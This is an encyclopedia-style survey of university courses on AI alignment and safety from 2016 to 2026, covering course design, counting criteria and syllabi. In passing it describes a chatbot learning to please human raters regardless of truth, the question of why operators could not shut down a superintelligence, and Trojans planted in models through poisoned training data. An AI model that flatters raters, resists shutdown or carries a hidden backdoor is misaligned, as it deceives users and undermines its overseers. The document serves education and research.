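# University courses on AI alignment and safety: their history and how they are run

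## What counts as a dedicated AI safety course

University courses on AI safety teach students how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Many focus on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A few universities offered such courses in 2018, and many more have started them since 2022. Computer scientists teach many of these courses, and mathematicians and philosophers also teach some.

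Daniel Brown, who teaches the University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, describes alignment as getting AI systems to do what people actually want them to do. In ordinary machine learning, engineers write down an objective, a numerical measure of success, and the system learns to score well on it. If the measure leaves out something that matters, the system can score well and still behave badly. For instance, a chatbot that learns from human ratings may learn to please the raters whether or not its answers are true. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. They call it a failure of inner alignment when the objective is sound but the trained system pursues something else. In Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, students study the alignment problem for an AI much smarter than humans in practically every domain, and ask why its operator could not simply modify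 it or shut it down.

AI safety is broader than alignment because it also covers misuse, where people use a working system to cause harm, and robustness failures, where a system breaks down on unfamiliar input or under deliberate attack. Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton University, *COS 598A* (2025), starts from the risks that present systems pose and the question of whether current safeguards are sufficient.

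AI safety also overlaps with AI ethics. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) distinguish safety education, where students learn to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies, from ethics education, where they study values, norms and effects on society. The distinction is less clear for bias and unfairness, which Tan and colleagues count among the risks that make safety education necessary.

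### Three tests

A dedicated AI safety course carries credit towards a university degree, is run by academic staff who are responsible for its content and grades, and has AI safety or alignment as its main subject. The last requirement excludes general courses that include only a lecture or a week on safety. For example, *Safety* (Chris Maddison, 2025) was a lecture in a University of Toronto course on topics in machine learning.

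Scott Niekum's AI Alignment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *CS 690S* (2026), passes all three. It carries three credits, a professor teaches and grades it, and every part of it bears on how to give machines the right objectives. But many of the early sessions would also fit a course on robot learning. Students begin with behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies human demonstrations, and then study inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers a person's goals from what the person does. Only later do they reach language models and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Niekum deliberately avoids committing the course to any one definition of alignment. The early material counts as alignment because of the purpose for which he teaches it, which a reader who sees only the session titles could miss.

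### Borderline cases

MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week, student-run reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its curriculum is close to that of a credit course, with weeks on outer and inner alignment, on oversight, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Participants meet weekly in small sections with teaching assistants and have no work between meetings. The group meets the test for subject but not the other two, because it advertises neither credit nor a faculty teacher.

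The safety course run by the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative is harder to classify. It is offered under DeCal, UC Berkeley's scheme for student-led classes. Students who propose a DeCal class must submit a syllabus, a letter of support from a faculty sponsor and a worksheet on the number of credit units. Such a class can carry credit and has a faculty member's support, but students teach it. The course therefore fails a strict reading of the staff test. A looser reading that accepts the sponsor's letter would include it and raise Berkeley's total.

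MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025) covers too broad a subject to count as a dedicated AI safety course. Kevin Esvelt and Michael Specter led its fourteen weekly meetings on threats to civilisation and ways to address them. On 19 March, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy led the session on aligning transformative AI, for which the recommended reading included recent alignment research. Other weeks covered nuclear strategy, engineered viruses, energy and surveillance. A student could finish the course with a fair grasp of why alignment matters but almost no training in how to work on it.

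The opposite difficulty arises at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, where specialists apply the safety label broadly. Its course list includes Principles of Robot Autonomy, Advanced Feedback Control Design, and State Estimation and Filtering, which covers how a machine works out its position or condition from noisy measurements. The centre has reason to include these courses, since engineers need the methods to keep robots and aircraft from crashing, but their main subject is control or robotics, and students took such courses long before anyone taught alignment. Two other courses on the list have a stronger claim to count, though their titles alone cannot settle it. Validation of Safety Critical Systems is explicitly about safety but not necessarily the safety of AI, and Governing Artificial Intelligence approaches the field through law and policy.

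### Catalogue terms

Many safety courses run under a special-topics number, which a department keeps for changing subjects so that it can offer a new course without adding it permanently to the curriculum. At UC San Diego, the topic of *CSE 190* (2025) may change every quarter, and a student may take it for credit up to three times if the topic differs. The university's *Tentative Course Offerings* lists courses on physics statistics and mobile computing under another such number, DSC 291, in a single term. Yu-Xiang Wang also used that number for *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), so a researcher cannot tell from the number alone what a course covers.

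A graduate seminar is a small advanced course where students read and discuss research papers and often finish with a project. Princeton has taught a seminar on AI safety and alignment under the same title but two course numbers, first with Elad Hazan and later with Henderson, so a count by course number would include it twice.

Cross-registration lets students of one university take a course at another. Yevgeny Liokumovich teaches the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) in Toronto and over Zoom. It is open to students from other universities, free of charge if their university sponsors the institute or is an affiliate. The course has a limit of 60 students and also admits auditors, who attend without earning credit. Stanford's CS 120, an introduction to AI safety, admits auditors only from within the university, and Stanford keeps no official record of them. Class sizes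 that include auditors are therefore hard to compare with official enrolments.

### Why counts differ

Length is one source of disagreement. The AI Index (2021), an annual Stanford report on AI, defined a course as at least 2.5 class hours a week for at least ten weeks. Under that rule, Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day intensive taught by Fazl Barez, would not count. The graduate course that Tan and colleagues designed in Japan would not count either. It meets for 3.5 hours a week over seven weeks, a total of 24.5 hours, which is half an hour below the 25-hour minimum, although the university treats it as equal to a full semester.

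Counts of alignment courses depend more on scope and on what the person counting knows. The University of Toronto (2024) ran a computer science course on alignment in winter 2024. According to the course description, this was, to its author's knowledge, the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course. Three of the four earlier courses were less than six months old, which dates them to the second half of 2023. The seminar that Hazan, in *Teaching*, dates to fall 2023 fits this recent group.

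At least two courses could be the one earlier course that the author in Toronto counted. Brown taught *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* at the University of Utah for three credit hours in fall 2022. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught "Safety and control for artificial general intelligence" at Berkeley in fall 2018, according to *ea syllabi and teaching materials*, a list that members of the effective altruism movement maintain by hand. (Artificial general intelligence means an AI system able to act competently across a broad range of domains.) The author in Toronto either had not heard of one of these courses or did not consider it a regular alignment course at a major university.

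The gap exists partly because other early courses covered a wider range of topics. A 2018 syllabus from Columbia University included European data protection law, national security and autonomous weapons. Someone counting alignment courses could reasonably exclude it, though a historian of AI safety teaching would want to include it. The Toronto figure is therefore consistent with a start in 2018. It is good evidence that regular alignment courses were still rare in early 2024 and that most were new, but it should not be treated as an exact total.

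Teachers still learn of one another's courses largely by word of mouth. In *Call for suggestions*, Boaz Barak (2025) asked readers of an online forum what a new graduate safety course at Harvard should cover. Readers pointed him to courses by Hazan and Henderson at Princeton, Roger Grosse at Toronto, and Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford. One commenter had been teaching AI safety in a philosophy department for a couple of years, a course that a search of computer science catalogues would miss. Liokumovich's list of similar courses for the Fields Institute contains three, taught by Grosse, Barak, and Lionel Levine at Cornell. Only Grosse's was also among those suggested to Barak.

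### What surveys measure

A search in December 2026 found no census of dedicated AI safety courses. Researchers have counted related things, and their figures are easy to mistake for evidence about AI safety teaching.

For its 2021 report, the AI Index team sent a questionnaire to 73 universities, and 18 answered. The number of undergraduate courses at those 18 that taught students to build or deploy a practical AI model rose from 102 in 2016–17 to 207 in 2019–20. Seven of the universities offered a stand-alone course on AI ethics. The published results contain no figure for safety courses, and neither Berkeley nor Toronto replied. In 2024 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments in North America, invited 149 academic units to take a survey, and 56 responded. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports that the survey grouped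 courses in AI, machine learning and robotics under the heading of AI.

The largest recent effort, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), counted degree programmes. The researchers searched the websites of 569 American institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, and found more than 350 undergraduate AI programmes. Their categories for required courses included responsible or ethical AI but not safety. About 38% of the 66 majors they analysed required an AI ethics course. They left electives for future research, and special-topics courses on alignment are usually electives. About a third of the web links their software first identified were wrong, and people had to check them by hand. A census of safety courses would probably take even more work, because teachers often put up a new course page each term, while degree pages tend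 to stay at one address.

Ethics teaching is much better documented than AI safety teaching. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 technology ethics syllabi by Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, and a review of 250 computing programmes, 33% of which required a separate ethics course. Another study found that 55% of programmes required some ethics teaching, a higher share because it also counted ethics lessons inside technical courses. A census of safety teaching would likewise have to decide whether to count lessons inside other courses.

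The closest thing to a survey of safety courses is Tan and colleagues' scan of public syllabi, which they call illustrative rather than exhaustive. Of the nine entries in their table, only Stanford's CS 120 and Hazan's Princeton seminar clearly pass the three tests. Carnegie Mellon's course on trustworthy AI is borderline. The rest include the Berkeley student-led class, the non-credit programmes of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and several courses on ethics or governance. The ratings also call for some caution, because Tan and colleagues describe the Princeton seminar in the text as having coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers, yet in the table they rate its technical practice as "Limited", meaning little or none.

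Official statistics cannot fill the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes data on AI education as "fragmented and lagging" and often uses figures for computer science as a whole instead. American universities have had a statistical code for degrees in AI and robotics since 2016, but very few use it, and a degree code cannot identify an individual elective.

That leaves the course pages, which are uneven evidence. Many only describe plans. The San Diego list is openly tentative, and the *Safeguarding the Future* syllabus still had one guest to confirm. Teachers also keep some material behind a login, as at the University of Toronto, where homework solutions and other non-public materials went onto an internal system. So courses with a well-kept public website are much easier to study, whatever their size or quality.

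## The first courses, 2018 to 2022

The websites of two courses from spring 2018 show how university teachers first handled AI safety. At Stanford, Dorsa Sadigh ran CS 521, a weekly series of guest talks. At Columbia, Chad DeChant taught COMS W3995, which combined safety with ethics and policy and involved far more reading and writing than CS 521.

Some seminars had covered AI safety before 2018. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on problems that machine learning researchers could start work on at once, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its objective. That autumn students discussed it in one session of *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016) at the University of Washington, whose other themes were explainable AI, AI with a human in the loop, and ethics. At UC Santa Barbara, a graduate seminar called CS595D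 was entirely about AI safety and bias. According to its *Course Description* (2016), students met for an hour a week, began with the Amodei paper and went on to biased datasets, stolen models and deliberate attacks on neural networks. Dedicated courses may therefore have begun in 2016, but it is unclear whether the organisers of CS595D were academic staff, so 2018 is the safer date.

### Stanford's speaker series

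Sadigh set up Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018) to examine the design of "safe and verified AI-based systems" from the viewpoints of industry and academia. Verification means checking rigorously, often by mathematical proof, that a system meets a stated requirement. Her list of topics also included fairness, misaligned rewards, resistance to attack, and policy. The class met for an hour and a half on Thursday mornings. The only stated requirement for credit was that students attend six of eight talks, not counting the opening and closing sessions, and record their attendance on an online form.

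The head of the autonomy team at Lyft's self-driving project opened the series on 5 April with a talk on moving fast while staying safe and on building redundancy into a vehicle's AI. A week later Harini Kannan of Google Brain explained adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them, and presented a defence she had helped to develop. Florian Tramèr, then a Stanford PhD student, covered the risks of running a model on someone else's computers, where the owner can see all the data and might tamper with the calculation. He described remedies from cryptography and statistics. Ken Shotts of Stanford's business school returned to cars, asking whether governments, companies or buyers should decide how far a car puts its passengers' safety above other people's.

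Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the talk closest to what researchers now call alignment. He spoke about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The method works well when success is easy to measure, but Christiano pointed out that many important tasks, such as making good policy, have no simple short-term measure. Better reinforcement learning could therefore make people extremely good at optimising profit or user engagement without helping them work out what they want. He discussed ways to train systems on detailed human evaluations, which are expensive to collect, and ways to use AI to improve on those evaluations.

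James Kapinski of Toyota then presented two ways to check machines that contain neural networks. One searches automatically for situations in which the machine breaks its requirements. The other derives a candidate proof of safety from simulations and tests it with automated reasoning. On 17 May Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California, spoke on the "near impossibility" of regulating the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said a regulator would need a way to detect AGI research and credible sanctions against rule-breakers, and he also wanted to embed parts of any standard in widely used technology. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley gave the last talk that went ahead, on keeping a robot within safe limits while it learns, with a quadrotor drone as her test case.

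The rule Sadigh first announced required students to attend six of eight designated talks for credit, so a student could have skipped both Christiano's and Cuéllar's. Talks by Dawn Song of Berkeley and Norberto Andrade of Facebook did not take place. Song's was one of the eight, so students had to attend six of the remaining seven unless Sadigh relaxed the rule.

### Columbia's reading course

DeChant was a PhD student in computer science with a first degree in philosophy and a master's in international relations. He proposed the course to his adviser, the engineer Hod Lipson, and the two created it together, according to Farabee's *Ethics 2.0* (2019). DeChant was the instructor and had a teaching assistant, so the course passes the staff test from the previous section only if a PhD student in charge of a class counts as academic staff.

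DeChant warned students that Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) would involve more reading, writing and discussion than most computer science classes. It met twice a week for 75 minutes. Students had to have taken at least one advanced course in a field such as machine learning, robotics or natural language processing, so they already knew something about how AI systems work. Many had also taken several philosophy courses as part of Columbia's core curriculum. DeChant told Farabee that teaching basic ethics as well would have been "very daunting" in a class that covered so much.

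The course had three required books. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the possibility and risks of machines far more capable than people. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* covers automated decisions about poor people, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* discusses teaching machines right from wrong. DeChant also suggested *Robot Law*, *Robot Ethics* and *Robot Ethics 2.0*.

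After a session with Lipson on the past and future of AI, the class spent four meetings on Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence and read all fifteen chapters of his book. DeChant also assigned critics. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had argued that the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control, was not near. The computer scientist Ed Felten had written a series of blog posts against the very idea of a singularity.

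Five more guests followed Lipson. The economist Joseph Stiglitz discussed AI's effects on incomes and employment, and Ana-Andreea Stoica lectured on fairness. Joanna Bryson took the session on whether robots deserve rights, Jeannette Wing took the one on mathematical methods for checking software, and Alondra Nelson took the last class. The table groups the readings in Columbia University's session plan by subject.

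| Subject | Assigned reading | Optional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*; Allen, "The singularity isn't near"; Felten, "Why the singularity is not a singularity"; Bryson, "Tomorrow comes today"; the AI100 report of 2016 | None |
| Policy and regulation | US national plan for AI research (2016); Crawford and Calo, "There is a blind spot in AI research"; Scherer on regulating AI; Weinberger, "Optimization over Explanation" | Calo, "AI Policy: A Roadmap"; Sunstein on the precautionary principle |
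| The economy | Ford, *Rise of the Robots* (two chapters); Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on productivity; Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth on technological anxiety; Metz on China and the White House; Frey and Osborne on jobs at risk; Harari on life without work; Stacey and Nicolaou on emerging economies; Korinek and Stiglitz on incomes | Mankiw on inequality; Keynes, "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren"; Frey and colleagues on automation and the 2016 election |
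| Fairness and policing | Eubanks, *Automating Inequality*; Chouldechova and colleagues, and Hurley, on child-protection hotlines; Angwin and colleagues, "Machine Bias"; Asher and Arthur on gun violence in Chicago; Human Rights Watch and Denyer on China; Dwork and colleagues, "Fairness Through Awareness"; Gabriel on fairer algorithms; Narayanan on definitions of fairness | Ferguson on predictive policing (an article and a podcast); Hvistendahl on social ranking in China |
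| Technical safety | Amodei and colleagues, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; Clarke and Wing on formal methods; Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" | Brundage on malicious use; Leike and colleagues, "AI Safety Gridworlds" |
| Machine ethics, rights and data protection | Wallach and Allen, *Moral Machines*; Bryson, "Patiency is not a virtue" and "Tomorrow comes today" again; a chapter from a Chinese book on AI strategy; Selbst and Powles on the right to explanation; Burgess on European data protection law | Heller on rights for robots; Solum on legal personhood |
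| National security and weapons | Allen and Chan on national security; Kania on Chinese power; Asaro and Lewis on banning or regulating autonomous weapons; Scharre, and a reply by Russell and colleagues, on "slaughterbots" | Kanwar, Crootof, Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and Morrow on the law of war |
| Explainability | Lipton, "The Mythos of Model Interpretability"; Olah and colleagues on the building blocks of interpretability | Kroll and colleagues, "Accountable algorithms" |
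| Closing sessions | Nussbaum, *Women and Human Development* (17 pages); US government report on the future of AI (2016); Buolamwini, "Gender Shades" | None |

DeChant added a few resources on adversarial attacks at the end, with no class attached to them.

Every student wrote a midterm paper of five or six pages. For the final project, students chose between a research paper of ten to twelve pages and a project involving coding. They had to give DeChant a plan and bibliography by 2 April and a rough draft by 18 April, and they gave five-minute presentations in May. There was also a final exam, which DeChant first described as a straightforward exam on the last day of class, but the session plan lists a take-home exam due on 29 April. According to Farabee, some students used their papers to devise ways for companies to pay users for their data. This topic suits a course on technology policy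 but has little to do with keeping AI systems under control.

### Two ideas of safety

Sadigh treated safety mainly as an engineering property that a designer specifies and then tests or proves. Most of the examples were cars, aircraft and robots. Car safety is also a useful teaching example because people broadly agree on what failure looks like. Christiano's talk dealt with the harder case where nobody can write the requirement down.

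DeChant used the word "safety" in two ways. On 19 March the class had a session called "Concrete AI Safety", with the Amodei paper and one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works with a person to achieve the person's goals without initially knowing them. The session three weeks later, called "AI Safety", was Wing's class on formal methods. One of its two readings was a paper Sadigh had co-written. On this topic, the two courses taught much the same thing. Sanjit Seshia, another co-author, gave a talk at Stanford that May with the same title as the paper. Sadigh recommended it to her students, although it was not part of her seminar.

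The rest of DeChant's course dealt with AI's effects on society, and only two of the 27 class meetings before the final presentations had "safety" in their titles. *College AI Courses Get an Ethics Makeover* (Hsu, 2018) described a wider move that spring to combine AI training with teaching on ethics and social issues, and much of the Columbia reading list belongs to that movement.

Advanced AI took up a minority of the time in both courses. At Stanford it was the subject of Cuéllar's talk and part of the motivation for Christiano's, and the two talks took about three of the course's twelve hours. At Columbia the Bostrom sessions took five of nearly thirty-four hours. Columbia spent a smaller share of its time on the subject but covered it in more depth, because students read a full-length argument and its critics and discussed them over two weeks. Stanford's students heard two specialists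 for one session each, with no assigned reading.

The workloads differed even more. A Stanford student could pass by listening, while a Columbia student had to read three books and dozens of articles, write a paper, sit an exam and finish a project. Neither course required students to train a model or run an experiment on safety, and coding was optional even at Columbia.

### Which courses lasted

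CS 521 became a regular course at Stanford University, whose *Speaker Schedule (2022)* lists ten talks. Several were again about cars and robots, but others covered newer topics. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford spoke about the risks of large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next. He focused on privacy, disinformation and unreliable shortcuts. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley argued that experiments on current systems can often reveal what future ones might do, and that researchers can use those experiments to design alignment techniques.

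In 2023 Sam Bowman of New York University and the AI company Anthropic devoted his talk to the motivations and open problems of AI safety research, but four of the ten speakers on Stanford University's *Speaker Schedule (2023)* discussed the control of robots or vehicles. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) still lists CS 521 as a spring seminar, with "Faculty rotation" in place of an instructor's name. There is no public record of the seminar from 2019 to 2021, so it may not have run every spring.

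It is less clear whether the Columbia course ran again. An undated biography from the Union of Concerned Scientists describes DeChant as having "created and teaches" it. The present tense could mean that the course ran a second time, or the biography could date from spring 2018, the only term with a known schedule. A speaker series is easier to keep going, because any of several professors can invite guests and take attendance. The Columbia course depended on DeChant, a PhD student with unusual training who would eventually graduate. Columbia was also working on another approach. In 2019 Augustin Chaintreau won a grant to build ethics into the whole undergraduate computer science curriculum, as Farabee reported.

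Open Philanthropy lists Critch and Russell's Berkeley course, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence", among the courses it did not fund but would have been excited to fund.

Daniel Brown's Utah course from fall 2022 looks much more like a standard technical class. Brown received one of Open Philanthropy's grants for developing courses. According to the University of Utah's *Course Syllabus* (2022), paper discussions counted for 30% of the grade. Each week students read the paper from the point of view of someone such as a peer reviewer, hacker or industry practitioner. Homework assignments of about four hours each counted for another 30%, quizzes for 10%, and a two-page literature survey and proposal for 10%. The remaining 20% was for a final project, which included a presentation and a report of up to six pages. Students could work on the project in teams of up to three,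 and anyone who didn't hand it in failed the course.

Brown taught the course again a year later, according to the University of Utah's *Course Syllabus* (2023). Most of that term's later sessions covered how a machine can use demonstrations, corrections and stated preferences to learn what people want, and how to check that it has learned correctly. The university's schedule lists a single 20 November session on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The course spent very little time on superintelligence, the topic Columbia students had started with four years earlier.

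A French course, the Turing Seminar, may date from the same academic year. The organisation EffiSciences reported in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* that it taught this accredited course through talks, workshops and exercises. The material came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum Richard Ngo had written for people studying outside a degree. *AI Safety 101* describes what is probably the same course, with ten two-hour sessions for master's students at the École normale supérieure (ENS Ulm) in Paris.

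Elsewhere, students might encounter alignment only in a lecture in another course. In a fall 2022 class at Princeton University, the lecturer showed how the language model GPT-3 gave different answers to a request for risk-free investments, depending on the text placed before the question. With some prompts it recommended a house, or gold, silver and cryptocurrency, but when prompted to be helpful it declined to comment. The lecturer attributed this behaviour to the model's training as a sophisticated form of autocomplete.

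### What teachers lacked

There was no standard textbook for technical courses on AI safety in these years. Leike (2016) had compiled a reading list, *AI safety syllabus*, for students who wanted to enter the field. Its textbooks covered neighbouring subjects such as machine learning, statistics, game theory and logic. For safety itself, he listed four research agendas, including the Amodei paper. He warned students that their universities might not teach some of the relevant areas, and suggested reading the books in their free time or looking for an online course. He advised PhD students to establish themselves in an ordinary field such as machine learning before turning to safety in their final year or two.

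The field's vocabulary was still unsettled. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) tried to connect technical research with risks to human survival, and introduced the term "prepotence" to help distinguish one kind of risk from another. Teachers who assigned such work had to teach its terms as well as its arguments.

Much of the other material was not in academic journals. The teacher of the winter 2024 Toronto course wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that the field had grown up mostly outside the academic mainstream, and that many of its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that made them hard to absorb or judge. The teacher therefore had students present papers on topics with a solid published literature, such as robustness, and lectured on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. Research methods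 were also hard to teach. A graduate course normally passes on a field's habits of work, but researchers in this field were still forming them, partly because they were studying risks from systems that did not yet exist.

Coursework was also scarce. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (2022) presented an online course to fill two gaps. Newcomers needed something better than a list of posts and papers, and Ngo's curriculum, which had reached hundreds of people, gave them a conceptual overview but did not introduce them to experimental research. The announcement also claimed that no existing course had lectures, readings and assignments, as university courses usually do. That is a fair description of teaching in experimental safety research, where a professor could not simply borrow a set of exercises, but it goes too far if it includes courses like DeChant's, which had all three.

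The early teachers worked around these gaps in different ways. Sadigh's guests brought their own material. DeChant used general books and had students write essays, which suit a subject full of open arguments. Brown assigned no textbook either, but he could draw on an established literature about how machines learn from people, with methods that students could program for homework. The teachers at ENS Ulm started writing the missing textbook after their course ended. An early chapter was on interpreting neural networks that process images, while the chapters on scalable oversight and governance were still in progress.

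## How courses spread after 2022 and how a new one is started

Daniel Brown's first course on human-AI alignment at the University of Utah was nearly over when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In fall 2023, at least two other American universities offered new courses on AI safety or alignment. By the end of 2026, teachers had also run such courses in Canada, Britain, Germany, India and China.

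### Courses from 2023 to 2026

Hazan taught one of the fall 2023 courses, an advanced seminar at Princeton that included game-theoretic approaches to alignment. The other, "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future", was in the philosophy department at Queens College, part of the City University of New York (CUNY). Its teacher explained the plan in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023). Students needed no knowledge of AI and little philosophy. They spent three weeks on how AI works before moving on to existential risk, superintelligence, machine consciousness and duties to future people. Two weeks in the middle covered how machines might learn values and why a capable system might pursue dangerous goals. Technical alignment had one week near the end, with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as the only reading.

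The University of Toronto followed with a course in winter 2024. Roger Grosse almost certainly taught it. His course appears in the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) and in the replies to Boaz Barak's *Call for suggestions*.

Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, created CS 120, the introduction to AI safety, according to his staff profile (Stanford's *Max Lamparth*). The earliest dated schedule is for fall 2024 (Stanford, 2024), and a second covers fall 2025 (Stanford, 2025). The course may be slightly older, since the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's course list (SERI's *Courses*) includes a spring course by Lamparth with the same title but a different number, STS 10, and no year.

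Peter Henderson taught Princeton's next seminar on the subject in spring 2025. Four more courses began that autumn. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, 2025) started at New York University's Shanghai campus on 1 September, and Shen spent part of the first lecture helping students decide whether the course suited them. Harvard's graduate course, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), which Barak described as covering both technical and societal questions, started on 4 September. *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) started at San Diego on 30 September, and Barez's five-day course at Oxford started on 13 October.

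In India, lectures for a course at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur began on 5 January 2026, according to the *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026). UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) was a winter course for computing students. Scott Niekum taught alignment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the spring, and the Five Colleges consortium, to which the university belongs, lists the course again for the fall in *Computer Science 690S* (2026). In Germany, Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping offered master's students at the University of Tübingen a summer course, *AI Safety* (2026), focused on large language models and AI agents. Yevgeny Liokumovich's mathematics course in Toronto began in September.

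The table is a sample of dedicated courses. Utah's course began before 2023 and is there for comparison.

| University | Course | Teacher | First known term | Known repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Utah | CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment | Daniel Brown | Fall 2022 | Fall 2023 |
| Princeton | COS 597Q AI Safety & Alignment | Elad Hazan | Fall 2023 | Same title as COS 598A, spring 2025 |
| Queens College, CUNY | Phil 122 Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future | Unconfirmed | Fall 2023 | None |
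| Toronto | AI Alignment (number unconfirmed) | Roger Grosse | Winter 2024 | None |
| Stanford | CS 120 Introduction to AI Safety | Max Lamparth | Fall 2024 | Fall 2025 |
| Princeton University | COS 598A AI Safety & Alignment | Peter Henderson | Spring 2025 | None |
| NYU Shanghai | CSCI-SHU 205 Human-AI Alignment | Hua Shen | Fall 2025 | None |
| Harvard | CS 2881R AI Safety | Boaz Barak | Fall 2025 | None |
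| UC San Diego | DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI | Yu-Xiang Wang | Fall 2025 | None |
| Oxford | AI Safety and Alignment | Fazl Barez | October 2025 | None |
| IIT Kharagpur | AI safety (number unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Spring 2026 | None |
| UC Santa Barbara | CMPTGCS 130A AI Alignment | Galen Pogoncheff | Winter 2026 | None |
| UMass | CS 690S AI Alignment | Scott Niekum | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 |
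| Tübingen | AI Safety (number incomplete) | Abdelnabi and colleagues | Summer 2026 | None |
| Toronto | MAT1510 Mathematics for AI Safety | Yevgeny Liokumovich | Fall 2026 | None |

Some of these courses may have started earlier than the dates given. For instance, it is unclear from Niekum's spring 2026 page whether he had taught the course before. The table includes the Santa Barbara course based only on its title, because the public listing has a teacher, a room and a time but no description.

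The table leaves out Stanford's MS&E338, on aligning superintelligence, because its date is unknown. The course probably dates from May 2023 or later, because its description mentions people who rank the risks of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison that became well known through a public statement many AI researchers signed that month. The table also leaves out CIS 7000 at the University of Pennsylvania, because its reported date of fall 2026 is unconfirmed.

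Five of the fifteen rows have a first known term in 2025 and five in 2026, compared with two each in 2023 and 2024. The rise is probably real, but the table may exaggerate it because recent course pages are easier to find than old ones. The Toronto teacher knew of three courses from late 2023. The table has only two, and one of them is the philosophy course, which a computer scientist in Toronto could easily have missed, so at least one early course is probably missing from the table.

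### From idea to timetable

A new course needs a teacher with enough interest to prepare it and enough standing to get it approved. Lamparth was a postdoctoral fellow, but three Stanford professors advised him on his research and teaching. Barak was already a professor and could move quickly. When he asked online for suggestions in 2025, he was still unsure what to put in a course that would start that fall, and one person who replied had already applied to take it. The *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) announced on 20 July, a little over six weeks before the first class, that the course would emphasize measurement and scale.

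Roy Rinberg, Barak's head teaching assistant, wrote *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* partly as a guide for anyone who wants to start a similar course elsewhere. One reader commented that the people most concerned about AI risk rarely had the opportunity to teach such a course, because of who ends up in academic computer science. The reader thought this was a bigger worry than teachers who were only somewhat concerned. This is one person's impression, but if accurate it would help explain why so much early teaching took place in student groups.

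Once a new course has a teacher, the quickest way to get it onto the timetable is often to use a course number the department already has. Harvard's official evaluation report, Harvard (2025), lists Barak's course as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", where ML stands for machine learning. The title suggests that Harvard can use the same course number for other topics. Shen's course also ran under the heading "Topics in Computer Science".

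Students may learn very little about a course from the catalogue. Edith Elkind's special-topics class at Northwestern, *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, is presumably about how to combine many people's preferences when deciding what an AI system should do. The listing has a time and a room, but in place of a description it has only a note to contact the department. At Tübingen, Abdelnabi and colleagues advertised their course under the placeholder "ML-4xxx" and promised more details later.

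The teacher also has to find readings and write assignments. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried to save teachers much of this work with Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* says that Dan Hendrycks had spent eight months on it. Professors could take recorded lectures, slides, readings and coursework from its seven parts, which began with a review of deep learning and ended with existential risk. In one of the five programming assignments, students tried ways to make models resist deliberate attacks. Another was about detecting Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. In the alignment assignment, students used tools for looking inside language models to find inconsistencies in how they handled ethics.

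Hendrycks also avoided assuming that students already took the danger of human extinction from AI seriously. This probably made the course easier to offer in an ordinary computer science department, where many students and colleagues would be sceptical. The course launched before two of the lectures and some of the notes were ready. The announcement included a request for anyone who wanted to run it at a university to get in touch, but it is unclear how many professors did.

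Barak's plans suggest one reason professors might not adopt a ready-made course. He wrote that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and did not intend to adopt any curriculum wholesale. He wanted about 80% of the course to be technical, and hoped that preparing it would make him study recent results he would otherwise have no time for. The Queens College teacher also wanted an alternative to the best-known online curriculum, but planned to recommend that curriculum to students towards the end of term.

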